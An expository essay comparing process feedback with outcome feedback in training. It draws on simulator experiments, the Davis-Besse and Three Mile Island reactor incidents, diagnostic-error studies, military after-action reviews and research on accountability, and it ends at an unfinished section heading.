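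*Designing Effective Feedback in Adaptive Training Systems* (Landsberg, Bailey and colleagues, 2016) reports that that advantage was limited to one part of the task. Trainees had to decide which target was most important to destroy, then call in fire on it. Process feedback helped them choose targets but did not improve their aim. They could already see where the munitions landed, and smoke and fire marked a hit, but nothing in the simulation showed whether they had chosen the right target. Landsberg and colleagues report the same result in a later experiment on this task.

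The shuttle arm experiment fits this pattern. The panel lights showed every trainee whether a grapple had worked, but an error such as backing up had no obvious consequence until the experimenter mentioned it. This explanation is tentative because none of these experiments varied whether people could see the result.

Landsberg and colleagues had 143 people look at ships through a simulated periscope and estimate each ship's angle. Everyone received explicit feedback, and some also received "environmental" feedback, cues within the task itself that showed whether they were right. The environmental feedback helped, and the researchers found no sign that its benefit depended on whether the explicit feedback was immediate or delayed, or on whether it covered one trial or several. Outcome feedback can evidently be good for training perceptual skills, at least when it is accurate and shows clearly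 how the response relates to the result.

### Feedback on what the trainee noticed

Process feedback can also cover how trainees interpret a situation, which Johnson's messages left out. Carroll, Padron and colleagues (2015), in *Effectiveness of Process Level Feedback at Training Tactical Decision Making*, divided decisions into four stages from a military model: observe, orient, decide and act. During simulated missions, trainees had to report what they saw, what it meant and what they could do about it. An observer could then tell whether someone had missed a cue, misunderstood the situation, chosen badly or carried out a good choice poorly.

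Forty-two men, only one of whom had formal military training, played the missions in the laboratory. One group learned how each mission had turned out and how well they had handled each of the four stages. The other learned only the results, such as whether they had met their objectives and how many civilians had died. The first group improved more on a combined score for the four stages (p = 0.032).

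It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the feedback. Before the practice missions, the first group spent 25 minutes learning about the four stages and practising the feedback method, while the other group learned how to prioritise casualties for treatment. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from knowing what the observers were looking for. The analysis compared decision-making scores, so it does not show whether the trainees completed more missions successfully.

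Carroll and colleagues then tried the method on a course for Marine sergeants. The five squad leaders who received feedback on each stage improved the most on a test of tactical judgement, but not significantly more than eight who received conventional feedback. Those eight wore physiological sensors and, unexpectedly, improved more than colleagues who had the same training without sensors. The researchers suggest that being monitored made them more engaged. If so, feedback may sometimes help partly because someone is paying attention to the trainee, regardless of the feedback's content.

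### When outcome feedback does as well or better

Stone found a clear advantage for outcome feedback in an experiment where 84 people chose between options that differed in several respects, much as apartments differ in rent, size and location. People who received outcome feedback chose more accurately and had a better idea of how well they were doing, while those who received feedback on their decision processes understood those processes better.

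The process feedback may have described how people were choosing without telling them how to choose better, which would explain this result. Similarly, people who did not know the right cue weights had gained little from seeing their own. Johnson's messages, by contrast, included the rule that the trainee should have followed. Stone also found that the effects depended on how hard people expected it to be to use the feedback.

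Another possibility is that people need both kinds of feedback, in the right order. Van Duyne, Jentsch and Bowers (2001), in *Comparing The Utility And Sequencing Of Different Types Of Feedback*, expected trainees on a simulated radar task to do best if they received process feedback before outcome feedback. By the end of training, people who received feedback of any type and in any order did better than those who received none, but the researchers found no support for the order they had predicted would work best.

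### How typical is the result?

The best-known meta-analysis of feedback does not establish whether Johnson's result is typical, because its 607 comparisons were between people who received feedback and people who did not, as Kluger and DeNisi (1998) explain in a later summary of their work. The average benefit of 0.41 standard deviations is therefore the effect of receiving feedback, not the advantage of process feedback over outcome feedback. Both of Johnson's groups received feedback, and the gap between them was about 0.9 standard deviations on the fifth attempt.

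*Timing Is Everything* (Pharmer, 2026) reviews research on computer-based teaching, which offers a more relevant comparison. Much of this research favours explanatory feedback, which tells learners why an answer was right or wrong, over outcome feedback alone. In a 2010 experiment by Mayer and a different Johnson, people learned about electric circuits from a game that played one sound for correct answers and another for incorrect ones. Those who also received explanations did better during training, on the final test and on a transfer task. Everyone heard the sounds, so the experiment shows the benefit of adding explanations to outcome feedback but does not show that explanations can replace it.

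In Pharmer's own experiments, people consistently preferred explanatory feedback to outcome feedback, but giving them the type they preferred did not reliably improve their learning. Their level of experience may be a better guide to which type to give. According to Pharmer's review, novices tend to benefit more from explanations, while experts do best with information about their performance, because explanations they do not need take up attention. Johnson's students were all new to the arm, so they should have benefited more from specific messages than experts would.

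## A misread reactor fault at Davis-Besse, then at Three Mile Island

Because an experimenter was watching for errors, Johnson's trainees heard about even those that had made no visible difference. Operators of a real plant may have nobody to do this, and when a fault ends harmlessly they can easily conclude that they handled it well. On 24 September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio mistook a leak for an excess of water, and no serious harm followed. On 28 March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania misread the same kind of leak in the same way, and the mistake destroyed their reactor.

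Babcock & Wilcox supplied both reactors. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate Three Mile Island, and its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* also covers the earlier incident.

### How a leaking reactor can look too full

In reactors of this type, pumps send water around a closed loop. The water, or coolant, picks up heat from the fuel in the core and gives it up in the steam generators. A pressure of about 150 atmospheres keeps it from boiling. A tank connected to the loop, called the pressurizer, controls the pressure with a cushion of steam above its water. If the pressure gets too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank opens. If the relief valve leaks, operators can shut a second valve on the same line, called the block valve.

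The rest of the loop is normally full, so the water level in the pressurizer is usually a good guide to how much water the whole loop holds. This stops being true when the relief valve sticks open. Steam escapes, the pressure falls, and the hot water elsewhere in the loop starts to boil. The new steam takes up much more room than the water did, so it pushes water up into the pressurizer. The level there rises even though the loop as a whole is losing water.

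A high level can therefore mean either too much water or a leak. Pressure helps tell them apart, because overfilling squeezes the steam cushion and raises the pressure, while a leak lowers it.

### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse was a new plant, still working up to full power, and was running at only 9%. A false signal shut a valve that supplied water to one of the steam generators. The coolant warmed and expanded, and the relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, later traced the failure to a relay missing from the valve's controls.

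Emergency pumps can force water into the loop when the pressure drops, a system known as high-pressure injection. The Davis-Besse operators interfered with it, apparently because they saw the water level in the pressurizer rising. This would have been sensible if the reactor had been too full, because even slight warming can raise the pressure dangerously in a loop with no steam cushion, which operators call "solid". The operators reasoned soundly from the false interpretation that the reactor was too full, and the falling pressure was evidence against that interpretation.

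About 20 minutes after the relief valve stuck, the crew closed the block valve, which stopped the leak. This was the right decision, but it did not justify their earlier decision to cut the injection. They had more time to act because the reactor had been running at only 9% power. Fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, but after running at 9% power it produces roughly a tenth as much as after running at full power. The operators had not chosen the power level with a leak in mind, so they were lucky to have the extra time.

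The NRC later analyzed the incident and found that it could have led to severe core damage if the operators had failed to close the block valve.

### Warnings that did not reach other crews

Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC investigated the incident. An NRC newsletter listed it under "valve malfunctions". This was accurate, but it directed attention to the equipment, and replacing a relay would not correct the operators' mistaken belief about the water level.

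Some people noticed the operators' mistake. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues that operators needed more precise instructions. He wrote that if the Davis-Besse incident had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered, possibly damaging the fuel. In January 1978 an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make this error. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which ran its own nuclear plants, analysed the combination of rising water level and falling pressure, and his analysis went to Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC.

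According to the Kemeny Commission, neither organisation passed any of this process feedback on to the plants, so the operators who needed it never received it.

Operators could not have learned much from results either. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before Three Mile Island, and the manufacturer had not told its customers. Even a crew that knew about all nine failures might have felt reassured, since none had damaged a core. But if each failure had a 10% chance of damaging the core, there would still be a 39% chance of seeing no damage in nine failures. Assuming the nine were independent and equally dangerous, the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the risk per failure extends up to 28%.

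### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island began at about four in the morning, with the reactor close to full power. The pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, and closed valves blocked the emergency supply. The generators boiled dry in under two minutes, according to the commission's report, as quoted in a reader's comment on Atomic Insights' *Was Three Mile Island an accident?* The relief valve had already stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed.

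High-pressure injection started automatically. The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rising, worried that the reactor was going solid (filling completely with water), and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The commission concluded that if the operators had left the injection alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

During the second hour, the operators also switched off the main coolant pumps, which were vibrating from pumping a mixture of steam and water. The remaining water then boiled away from the top of the core. More than two hours into the accident, someone closed the block valve, as the Davis-Besse crew had done after 20 minutes. This stopped the leak but did not replace the lost water, and for long periods that day the injection remained off or too low. According to a summary by the Institution of Chemical Engineers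 (IChemE), officials did not publicly declare an emergency until 2 hours and 50 minutes after the start.

| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Power beforehand | 9% | Close to 100% |
| Gauges | Level rising, pressure falling | Level rising, pressure falling |
| Operators' response | Interfered with injection | Cut injection by over 90% |
| Time until leak stopped | About 20 minutes | Over 2 hours |
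| Result | No serious consequences | Severe core damage |

The commission estimated that the metal cladding had failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. It cited an estimate that at most a few tons of fuel had become liquid, but inspections in the 1980s showed that about half the core had melted. Little radioactive iodine escaped, and the coolant loop alone retained about 500,000 times as much. The commission put the cost at between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the owners could repair the reactor, but they never restarted it.

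Operators did better at Crystal River in Florida less than a year later. The NRC's *Information Notice No.80-10* (1980) describes how an electrical fault opened the relief valve and left about 70% of one set of instruments dead or inaccurate. The operator decided he did not know enough to justify stopping the injection. He let the pressurizer fill completely, and water burst a safety disk on a drain tank. Earlier crews had tried hard to avoid filling the pressurizer, but the NRC judged his decision correct.

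### Near misses that pass for successes

Poor communication may be only one reason the industry learned so little from Davis-Besse. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that people tend to count a near miss as a success, even though luck helped prevent a failure.

In their first study, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission ended in success, a near miss or failure. In the near miss, a design flaw caused a problem after launch, and the spacecraft survived only because of the way it happened to be facing the sun. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure.

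This result goes a little further than the usual demonstrations of outcome bias. Participants who read about the near miss had direct evidence of a flaw, which those who read about the success lacked, but that evidence barely affected their ratings.

Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses affect what people do next. Students chose each day's activities for a simulated Mars rover, with payoffs that depended on how well they did. They all saw data on past failures and estimates of the chance of wheel damage, but only one group also got a paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often.

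This could be a reasonable response, because surviving a danger is some evidence that it is smaller than one thought. But Dillon and Tinsley found that this explanation did not fit well, because people who knew about near misses felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Their explanation is that people's feeling of risk no longer matched the risk they had calculated, and that they acted on the feeling.

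Expertise does not seem to prevent this. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes an experiment on flood insurance in which both members of the public and specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters bought less cover after a near miss, even though they had information indicating a high risk.

The effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, which found that people take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and less when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. The Babcock & Wilcox engineer took the second view of Davis-Besse when he asked what would have happened at full power.

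Organisations may be able to encourage that view. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports on a study of problems during unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010, which found that NASA was better at recognising near misses when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. This is only a correlation, though, and leaders may emphasise safety when everyone is already more alert, such as after an accident.

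### Faulty diagnoses that did no harm

Accident reports cannot show how often mistakes cause no harm, because investigators seldom look closely at days when nothing went wrong. Hospital records are better for this, since reviewers can examine the reasoning in every case, whatever the result.

In *Relating Faults in Diagnostic Reasoning With Diagnostic Errors and Patient Harm*, Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues (2012) did this for 247 patients with shortness of breath at five Dutch hospitals. Seven recently retired specialists first agreed on the steps a good diagnosis should include. Four of them then read the records and looked for reasoning faults that had contributed, or could have contributed, to a wrong, late or missed diagnosis. They found 565 faults in 163 of the records.

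| | No diagnostic error or harm | Diagnostic error, harm or both |
|---|---|---|
| At least one fault (163 patients) | 119 | 44 |
| No fault found (84 patients) | 74 | 10 |

Of the patients whose physicians had reasoned faultily, 73% had neither a diagnostic error nor any harm. Good reasoning still mattered, since 27% of these patients had a bad result, compared with 12% of those whose physicians had made no reasoning faults. But 119 of the 193 good results (62%) followed at least one fault.

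One physician did not order the electrocardiogram needed to rule out a rhythm disorder in a patient with an abnormal heart rate. The patient turned out not to have the disorder. In another case, the physicians probably missed a serious urinary infection, but antibiotics prescribed for a different illness seem to have prevented any harm. The reviewers examined 72 cases in which a fault had caused no known harm. Someone found the right diagnosis in time in 18 of them, treatment for the wrong diagnosis also helped the missed one in 16, the patient was lucky in 11, and the fault was too minor to matter in six. In the other 21, nobody knew whether the patient had been harmed.

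Zwaan interviewed 48 of the physicians and classified the causes of 476 faults. In 58% of these, the physician had acted deliberately without realising that the action was wrong. A physician who doesn't realise this has little reason to reconsider the action after a good result. One physician said of a physical test that the reviewers thought necessary, "I never do that; to me, it is never an important factor."

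These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement, which was not very consistent. When two reviewers independently read the same 25 records, they agreed 76% of the time on whether there was any fault, but much of that agreement could have been chance (a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The reviewers also set a low threshold for a fault. In 12% of the classified cases, the physician reported doing the right thing but not writing it down. The true share of patients whose physicians reasoned badly may therefore be well below 66%.

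Zwaan and colleagues say in their discussion that the physicians accepted 98% of the faults. Their description of the method supports the weaker claim that the reviewers still considered 98% of them faults after hearing the physicians' explanations.

The reviewers also knew how each patient had fared. Zwaan and colleagues think hindsight had little effect, because most of the records with faults had no bad result. This is good evidence that the reviewers were not just finding fault with bad results. But cases with a diagnostic error had 4.7 faults on average, against 1.9 in the others, and reviewers may still have searched harder when they knew something had gone wrong.

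An earlier Dutch study by Zwaan and other colleagues, summarised in PSNet's *Patient record review of the incidence, consequences, and causes of diagnostic adverse* (2014), examined diagnoses that had harmed patients. That design can help explain the harm, but it cannot show how often the same faults cause no harm.

Reviewers agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.63) in *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, a study of 2,057 consultations at 21 English general practices. They found missed opportunities to make a correct or timely diagnosis in 89 consultations (4.3%), and judged that fewer than half of these (37%) led to moderate or severe avoidable harm. The rate of missed opportunities is much lower than the Dutch rate of faults, partly because the patients were a random sample of adults seeing a family doctor and partly because the reviewers looked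 for something narrower.

### Hindsight and training

It is easy to judge the reactor crews unfairly, because the gauge readings are easy to interpret once you know the valve was stuck. The operators at Three Mile Island faced more than 100 alarms early in the accident and could not silence the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour and a half behind. Operators at the Beznau plant in Switzerland identified a stuck relief valve in about three minutes, with a mechanical indicator in the control room that showed the valve's actual position.

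The crews were also doing what their instructors had taught them. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse on the night of the incident there, argues this in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. Devanney's history of the two events, *A Little Background*, says instructors drilled operators never to let the pressurizer fill. In their simulator, the level and the pressure rose and fell together, so the operators had never practised with one rising and the other falling. The Kemeny Commission also found the training deficient and the emergency procedures inadequate.

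Baxter's (2000) thesis on aviation incidents, *State Misinterpretation in Flight Crew Behaviour*, uses Three Mile Island as its first example of people misjudging the state of a system. It also quotes the physicist Ernst Mach, who wrote in 1905 that knowledge and error have the same mental sources and "only success can tell one from the other". Davis-Besse is a counterexample, because success there could not distinguish knowledge from error.

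Hindsight affects how we read the warnings too. Investigators looked for them after the accident, when they knew which ones mattered. The NRC and the manufacturer must have received many other warnings about faults that never hurt anyone, and it is hard to say how much these stood out. But the engineers who wrote them had seen only a harmless incident, and they worked out the danger by asking what the operators had believed and what would have happened at higher power. A government-commissioned safety study had also concluded in 1974 that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks the NRC concentrated on, and could be just as serious.

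The operators' training is a good defence of them, but it makes the missed lesson more important. If one crew had misread the gauges through carelessness, its supervisor could have dealt with the problem. Because the mistake came from the training, other crews were likely to make it too, and correcting it only at Davis-Besse would not have helped them.

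## Soldiers and plant operators reviewing their own decisions

If someone had asked the Davis-Besse crew what they thought the rising water level meant, the answer might have revealed their mistake. Soldiers answer such questions in an after-event review, a structured discussion of what they did during a task, why they did it and what to change. Armies call it an after-action review, and hospitals usually call it a debriefing.

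The US Army developed the after-action review in the 1970s, drawing partly on the work of Second World War historians who had interviewed soldiers straight after battle. Before then, a senior officer would lecture the unit on its mistakes. *Enhancing your practice*, a guide to debriefing for radiologists, says this did more harm than good. In the new format, the leader asks open questions and the soldiers criticise their own performance. NWCG's *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews* (2023), a history distributed to American wildfire crews, reports that line officers took a decade to accept the method fully. The turning point was the Gulf War, when small groups of soldiers began holding reviews on their own initiative, in foxholes and around vehicles.

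### How a review runs

*Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations* lists four questions that these reviews typically cover. Suppose a soldier has to find several points in the desert from a memorised route, and reaches the third one on time. The review might go like this:

1. What was supposed to happen? The soldier planned to walk north up a dry riverbed, with a hill on his right, until it met another riverbed at the third point.
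2. What actually happened? He arrived on time, but he remembers the hill being on his left.
3. Why was there a difference? He had walked up the wrong riverbed, on the far side of the hill. The two riverbeds meet at the third point, so the mistake made no difference.
4. What can he learn from it? Next time he will check where the hill is before he sets off.

A commander who looked only at the score would have recorded a success.

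Some versions split the third question in two. Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues (2022), in *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance*, asked people which of their actions had helped them reach the goal and which had got in the way. The review leader made sure everyone answered every question but did not supply the answers.

*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013), the best-known meta-analysis of the method, includes that restraint in its definition. To count as a debrief, a session had to have participants work out lessons for themselves, discuss a specific event, aim to improve rather than to be graded, and use more than one source of information, such as a second person or a video. Johnson's shuttle-arm trainees did not take part in a debrief by this definition, because they listened to an experimenter read out their errors.

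### Reviewing successes as well as failures

Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, tested whether soldiers learn more if they review what went right as well as what went wrong. They worked with an elite unit of the Israel Defense Forces known for its rigorous reviews, though in basic training those reviews dealt almost entirely with failures.

The participants were 98 men aged 18 to 20 on a navigation course. In each exercise, a soldier memorised a route and then spent several hours walking it alone, trying to reach about five points as quickly as possible without using a map. His score depended mainly on how many points he found and how long he took. Afterwards he reviewed the exercise with a commander for about 15 minutes.

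In the first week, both companies trained as usual. In the second week, one company went on reviewing only failures, while commanders in the other also asked about the decisions that had led to success. Both kinds of review took about 14 minutes, so the second company did not simply get more attention. Two months later, both companies reviewed successes and failures.

Ellis and Davidi compared scores on the last three exercises of the second week, which became harder from day to day.

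| Exercise | Reviewed failures only | Reviewed failures and successes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 54.4 | 46.4 |
| Second | 65.7 | 63.9 |
| Third | 71.3 | 76.4 |

The company that reviewed both improved by 30 points, and the other improved by 17. Ellis and Davidi report this difference as significant at the 5% level, but their F value (3.795, with 1 and 74 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p value of about 0.055.

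It is also unclear how much of the difference came from the reviews. The company that improved more had started lower, so it may just have been catching up. Ellis and Davidi reply that it overtook the other company, but its final lead was only five points. If the two groups were about the same size, a gap that large would arise by chance roughly a third of the time.

A bigger problem is that the army did not let the researchers assign soldiers individually. With only two companies, any other difference between them, including their commanders, could explain the result. The companies also trained a week apart, so the moonlight may have differed, and soldiers gave a full moon as one explanation for how they had done.

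The army also refused to include a group that reviewed only successes or a group that had no reviews, so the experiment cannot show how much reviews help in general. It does give some reason to think that time spent reviewing successes is not wasted.

### How the soldiers explained what happened

The result for the soldiers' explanations is clearer. Ellis and Davidi interviewed ten men from each company at three stages of the course. Each man described one success and one failure and gave all the reasons for them. The researchers drew each explanation as a diagram, called a cause map, and counted the factors in it.

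| Average number of factors | Success, failures-only company | Success, company reviewing both | Failure, failures-only company | Failure, company reviewing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of week 1 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| End of week 2 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| End of week 3 (both companies reviewing both) | 7.1 | 9.1 | 6.9 | 7.4 |

At first, both companies had much less to say about successes than about failures. By the end of the second week, the company that had been reviewing successes gave nearly twice as many factors for them as the other company did. The other company caught up considerably once it started reviewing successes too, which makes it less likely that the first company was simply more talkative. The first company also gave fuller explanations of failures at the end of the second week, so discussing successes does not seem to have reduced its thinking about failures.

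The content of the explanations also changed. Early on, soldiers tended to attribute a success to something immediate, such as how they had felt or a choice they had made along the way. Later, they more often attributed it to how they had planned and studied the route.

Longer explanations are not necessarily more accurate, though. Ellis and Davidi did not check whether the factors the soldiers named had affected the result, and the interviews took place two hours after a review, when the men may have been repeating what they had just discussed. Luck matters most for spotting unearned successes. The researchers had a category for it, with examples such as finding two points by chance, but soldiers mentioned it fewer than three times in each of the 12 sets of interviews. So the reviews got soldiers to think about their successes, but there is little sign that the reviews often uncovered lucky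 ones.

### Why people seldom examine a success

A failure shows that something in the plan or its execution was wrong, and people can start looking for the mistake where the result differed from what they expected. When they succeed, the final result matches their expectations, so a mistaken belief can survive unless someone also compares those expectations with events along the way. In the example above, the only clue to the mistake was that the hill was on the wrong side.

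People also have less motive to examine their successes. Ellis and Davidi cite the psychologist Bernard Weiner, who argued that people who expect to succeed, and do, are unlikely to ask why. In a 2004 study by Zakay, Ellis and Shevalski, the worse an event's results were, the more thorough an effort managers recommended to learn from it, and they saw a need for follow-up checks only when the results were bad. Much the same habit leads people to count near misses as successes.

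*6 Principles of Effective Feedback*, from ShadowBox Training, a company whose method is described below, argues instead that neither success nor failure is inherently better for learning, because what matters is why the result came about. This is reasonable advice for a coach who will ask why either way, but the soldiers' first interviews suggest that people left to themselves ask why mostly about failures.

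### How much reviews help

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found that reviews improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average, or 0.54 without three unusually large results. They describe the first figure as a 25% improvement, which seems to mean a gain of 25 percentile points, not a 25% rise in scores. An effect of 0.67 would put the average person who had reviews at about the 75th percentile of people who did not, 25 points above the middle.

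In 29 of the samples, researchers compared people's performance before and after the reviews, so any improvement from practice alone was counted as an effect of the reviews. The other 17 samples had a control group that received no treatment, and their average effect was 0.72, compared with 0.63 in the before-and-after samples. This suggests that practice alone does not explain the improvement, although many of the studies did not assign people at random.

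Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, found a larger average effect of 0.79 across 61 studies. Their analysis covered several kinds of training result, including, according to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies, satisfaction and confidence. An appraisal by the Australian Catholic University (ACU) rates the meta-analysis's quality as fairly low, noting that the studies used different designs, the tests for publication bias gave mixed results, and there was no analysis of how much the effects varied.

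These averages show that people usually do better after reviews than before them or without them, but not that reviewing the process works better than learning the outcome.

The experiment by Muñoz and colleagues addresses that question more directly, because everyone in it saw their score. Students practised escaping from a burning building in a computer simulation, and were randomly assigned either a ten-minute review or an unrelated reading exercise between attempts. When 84 students came back about 12 weeks later, those who had done reviews had lost slightly more of their skill but regained it slightly faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. The study had a good chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit but could easily have missed a small one. Muñoz and colleagues also describe a trial by Morgan and others in which anaesthetists who had a review scored 3.5%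 higher six to nine months later, while a control group did not improve.

Recent work has mostly compared one kind of review with another. In *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, a randomised pilot study from 2026, teamwork improved by similar amounts whether or not a facilitator led the review. People who had a facilitator thought their review was more effective, but they performed no better. Every group had a review, so the study cannot separate the effect of reviewing from that of practice.

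Earlier evidence on leaders is mixed too. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found a much larger effect for reviews with a leader (0.75) than for those without one (0.25), but only two samples had no leader. Keiser and Arthur found that teams did best when they led their own reviews.

### Reviewing the process or the result

An experiment with a simulated fishing fleet compared the two kinds of review directly. A fishery suits this comparison because an oversized fleet can bring in excellent catches for years while it uses up the fish stock. A manager who looks only at the catch may conclude that the fleet should grow.

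In *Improving Decision Making and Learning in Dynamic Tasks*, participants managed a fishing fleet in a computer simulation. One group had a debriefing about the process, another about outcomes, and a control group had none. The process debriefing improved performance, and it helped people understand the fishery and develop useful rules of thumb. The outcome debriefing made people more efficient at reaching decisions, which the researcher had not expected, and more consistent in their strategy. These gains are less valuable than they sound, because someone can be quick and consistent with the wrong strategy.

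*Incorporating Feedback into the Military Decision Making Process* (Smith, 1998), a US Army monograph, describes similar evidence from an experiment on teams by John Hollenbeck and colleagues at Michigan State University. In each team, a leader made decisions using advice from staff. Teams that received feedback on their process decided more accurately than teams that heard only the outcomes. The feedback helped leaders most in judging how much weight to give each adviser, a skill that did not improve with experience alone. This makes sense, because a bad result does not show which adviser was wrong.

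Smith wanted army staffs to hold a short review as soon as they had written their orders, before anyone carried them out. Outcome bias cannot affect a review at that point, because there is no outcome yet. He also wanted this review to be more prescriptive than a normal after-action review, with less left for the staff to discover.

### Comparing priorities with experts'

In ShadowBox training, trainees also review their decisions before they know the outcome. The scenario pauses at important moments, and trainees rank possible actions, goals or pieces of information to look for. They then compare their rankings with those that experts made earlier for the same moments.

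Montague (2015), in *Military training strategy improves operator performance*, describes a test of ShadowBox on a realistic simulator of a plant that makes ethylene, a raw material for plastics. Operators who had used ShadowBox finished the scenarios faster and were 26% better at identifying the root cause of the problem. The improvement in identifying the root cause matters more here than the speed, because it means the operators had the right interpretation.

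These figures come from a test run by Joseph Borders and Gary Klein, who develop ShadowBox. Montague's short article leaves out how many operators took part, whether the 26% is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points, and what training, if any, the operators had in the comparison condition. The result is promising, but it needs an independent test with published data.

The company gives a practical reason for asking about priorities. In one of its safety projects, it found that operators often knew the right answer in routine situations but not why it was right, so they could not adapt when the situation changed. Judged by outcome feedback, these operators would have seemed to be doing well.

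### Unreliable memories and mistaken experts

A review depends on people's memory of what they were thinking, which may be wrong. Once a soldier knows that he reached the third point, he may recall being surer of the route than he was. Ellis and Davidi acknowledge this danger but argue that a review lets people check their account against someone else's. In their experiment, though, each soldier had walked alone. The commander knew where the difficult decisions were but had only the soldier's account of how he had made them.

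People can misreport even their own recent actions. *Culturally adapted meta-debriefing*, a 2025 study in Chile, covered 15 sessions in which an instructor coached people who lead reviews. Observers recorded the instructor actively redirecting these people in 76% of sessions, but the instructors reported this in only 27%.

Objective records such as video can correct some of these mistakes. Keiser and Arthur found that reviews worked better with such records, but Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had earlier found almost no difference (effect sizes of 0.66 with them and 0.62 without). Even so, a video would show the soldier walking up the wrong riverbed but not which riverbed he thought he was in.

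Recording people's beliefs at the time is safer, as when Carroll's trainees reported during a mission what they saw and what it meant. ShadowBox similarly collects the trainee's ranking before showing the experts'. Even then, people may say what they think will make them look competent. *How organizations learn*, a study of post-flight reviews in an Israeli F-16 squadron, found that the reviews also served as social comparison and control, which gives pilots some reason to describe their decisions favorably.

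The experts can also be wrong, and trainees may not notice. Smith describes experiments by the psychologists Brehmer and Hagafors in which people made decisions using the judgements of several experts. When one expert was less accurate than the others, people relied on that expert a little less, but still too much. ShadowBox Training accepts that in some fields, such as picking individual stocks or making long-term political forecasts, experience never produces reliable intuition, so a panel of experts in those fields could agree and still have nothing useful to teach.

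Agreeing with experts is not enough, even when their expertise is real. If someone had asked reactor instructors in 1978 to rank an operator's priorities during a leak, many would probably have given a high rank to keeping the pressurizer from filling. A trainee who matched their ranking would have learned the mistake that destroyed the core at Three Mile Island. Testing the ranking on a simulator could reveal such an error, but only if the simulator behaves like the plant, and the reactor crews' simulator did not.

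## Forecasters judged on method or on accuracy

People who know that someone will judge their reasoning may reason more carefully, or they may work out what the judge wants to hear. Psychologists use "accountability" to mean expecting to answer to someone else. Under process accountability, people answer for how they reached a decision, and under outcome accountability, they answer for how it turned out. Accountability differs from feedback, since someone can learn a result without having to answer for it.

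### The laboratory case for judging the method

In laboratory experiments, process accountability has usually led to better judgements than outcome accountability. In two experiments that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates published in 1996, people judged how likely it was that others held particular attitudes. Some expected an interview about how they had made their judgements, while others could earn money for accurate ones. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure without guidance.

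*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) reports fairly narrow benefits from process accountability, which means making people answer for their method. Process accountability did not improve overall accuracy in either experiment. In the first, it improved calibration. People are well calibrated when events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. In the second, it improved discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to true things than to false ones. People who answered for their method also paid more attention to irrelevant information.

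Lerner and Tetlock's *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) reviews when accountability reduces bias and when it makes bias worse. According to Sluga's summary of this research in *Hour of Judgment* (2021), accountability works best when people learn about it before they see the evidence and do not know their audience's views. In one of Tetlock's experiments, accountability stopped people giving too much weight to the evidence they saw first, but only if they knew from the start that they would have to justify their judgement. People who learn this after committing themselves tend to defend their decision.

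The effect of process accountability also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found in three studies that process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability on simple tasks, where each cue adds a fixed amount to the answer, as in the lens model. Process accountability had no such advantage when the cues combined in more complex ways.

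Hoffmann and colleagues found no benefit from having people explain their estimates, even on a simple task. Their participants, 144 in one experiment and 110 in another, learned to estimate how toxic a bug was from pictures showing its legs, antennae, wings and spots. Everyone made 250 practice estimates and saw the right answer after each. On 20 of these, chosen at random, one group also had to explain the estimate well enough for someone else to reproduce it. When they later judged new bugs, this group's typical error was 6.2 points on a 50-point scale in both experiments, against 5.5 and 5.8 for people who had explained nothing. The statistical analysis favoured no effect on accuracy. People who gave better explanations were no more accurate. The only clear effect was that people felt slightly less sure of an estimate they had just explained.

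### A ten-month tournament

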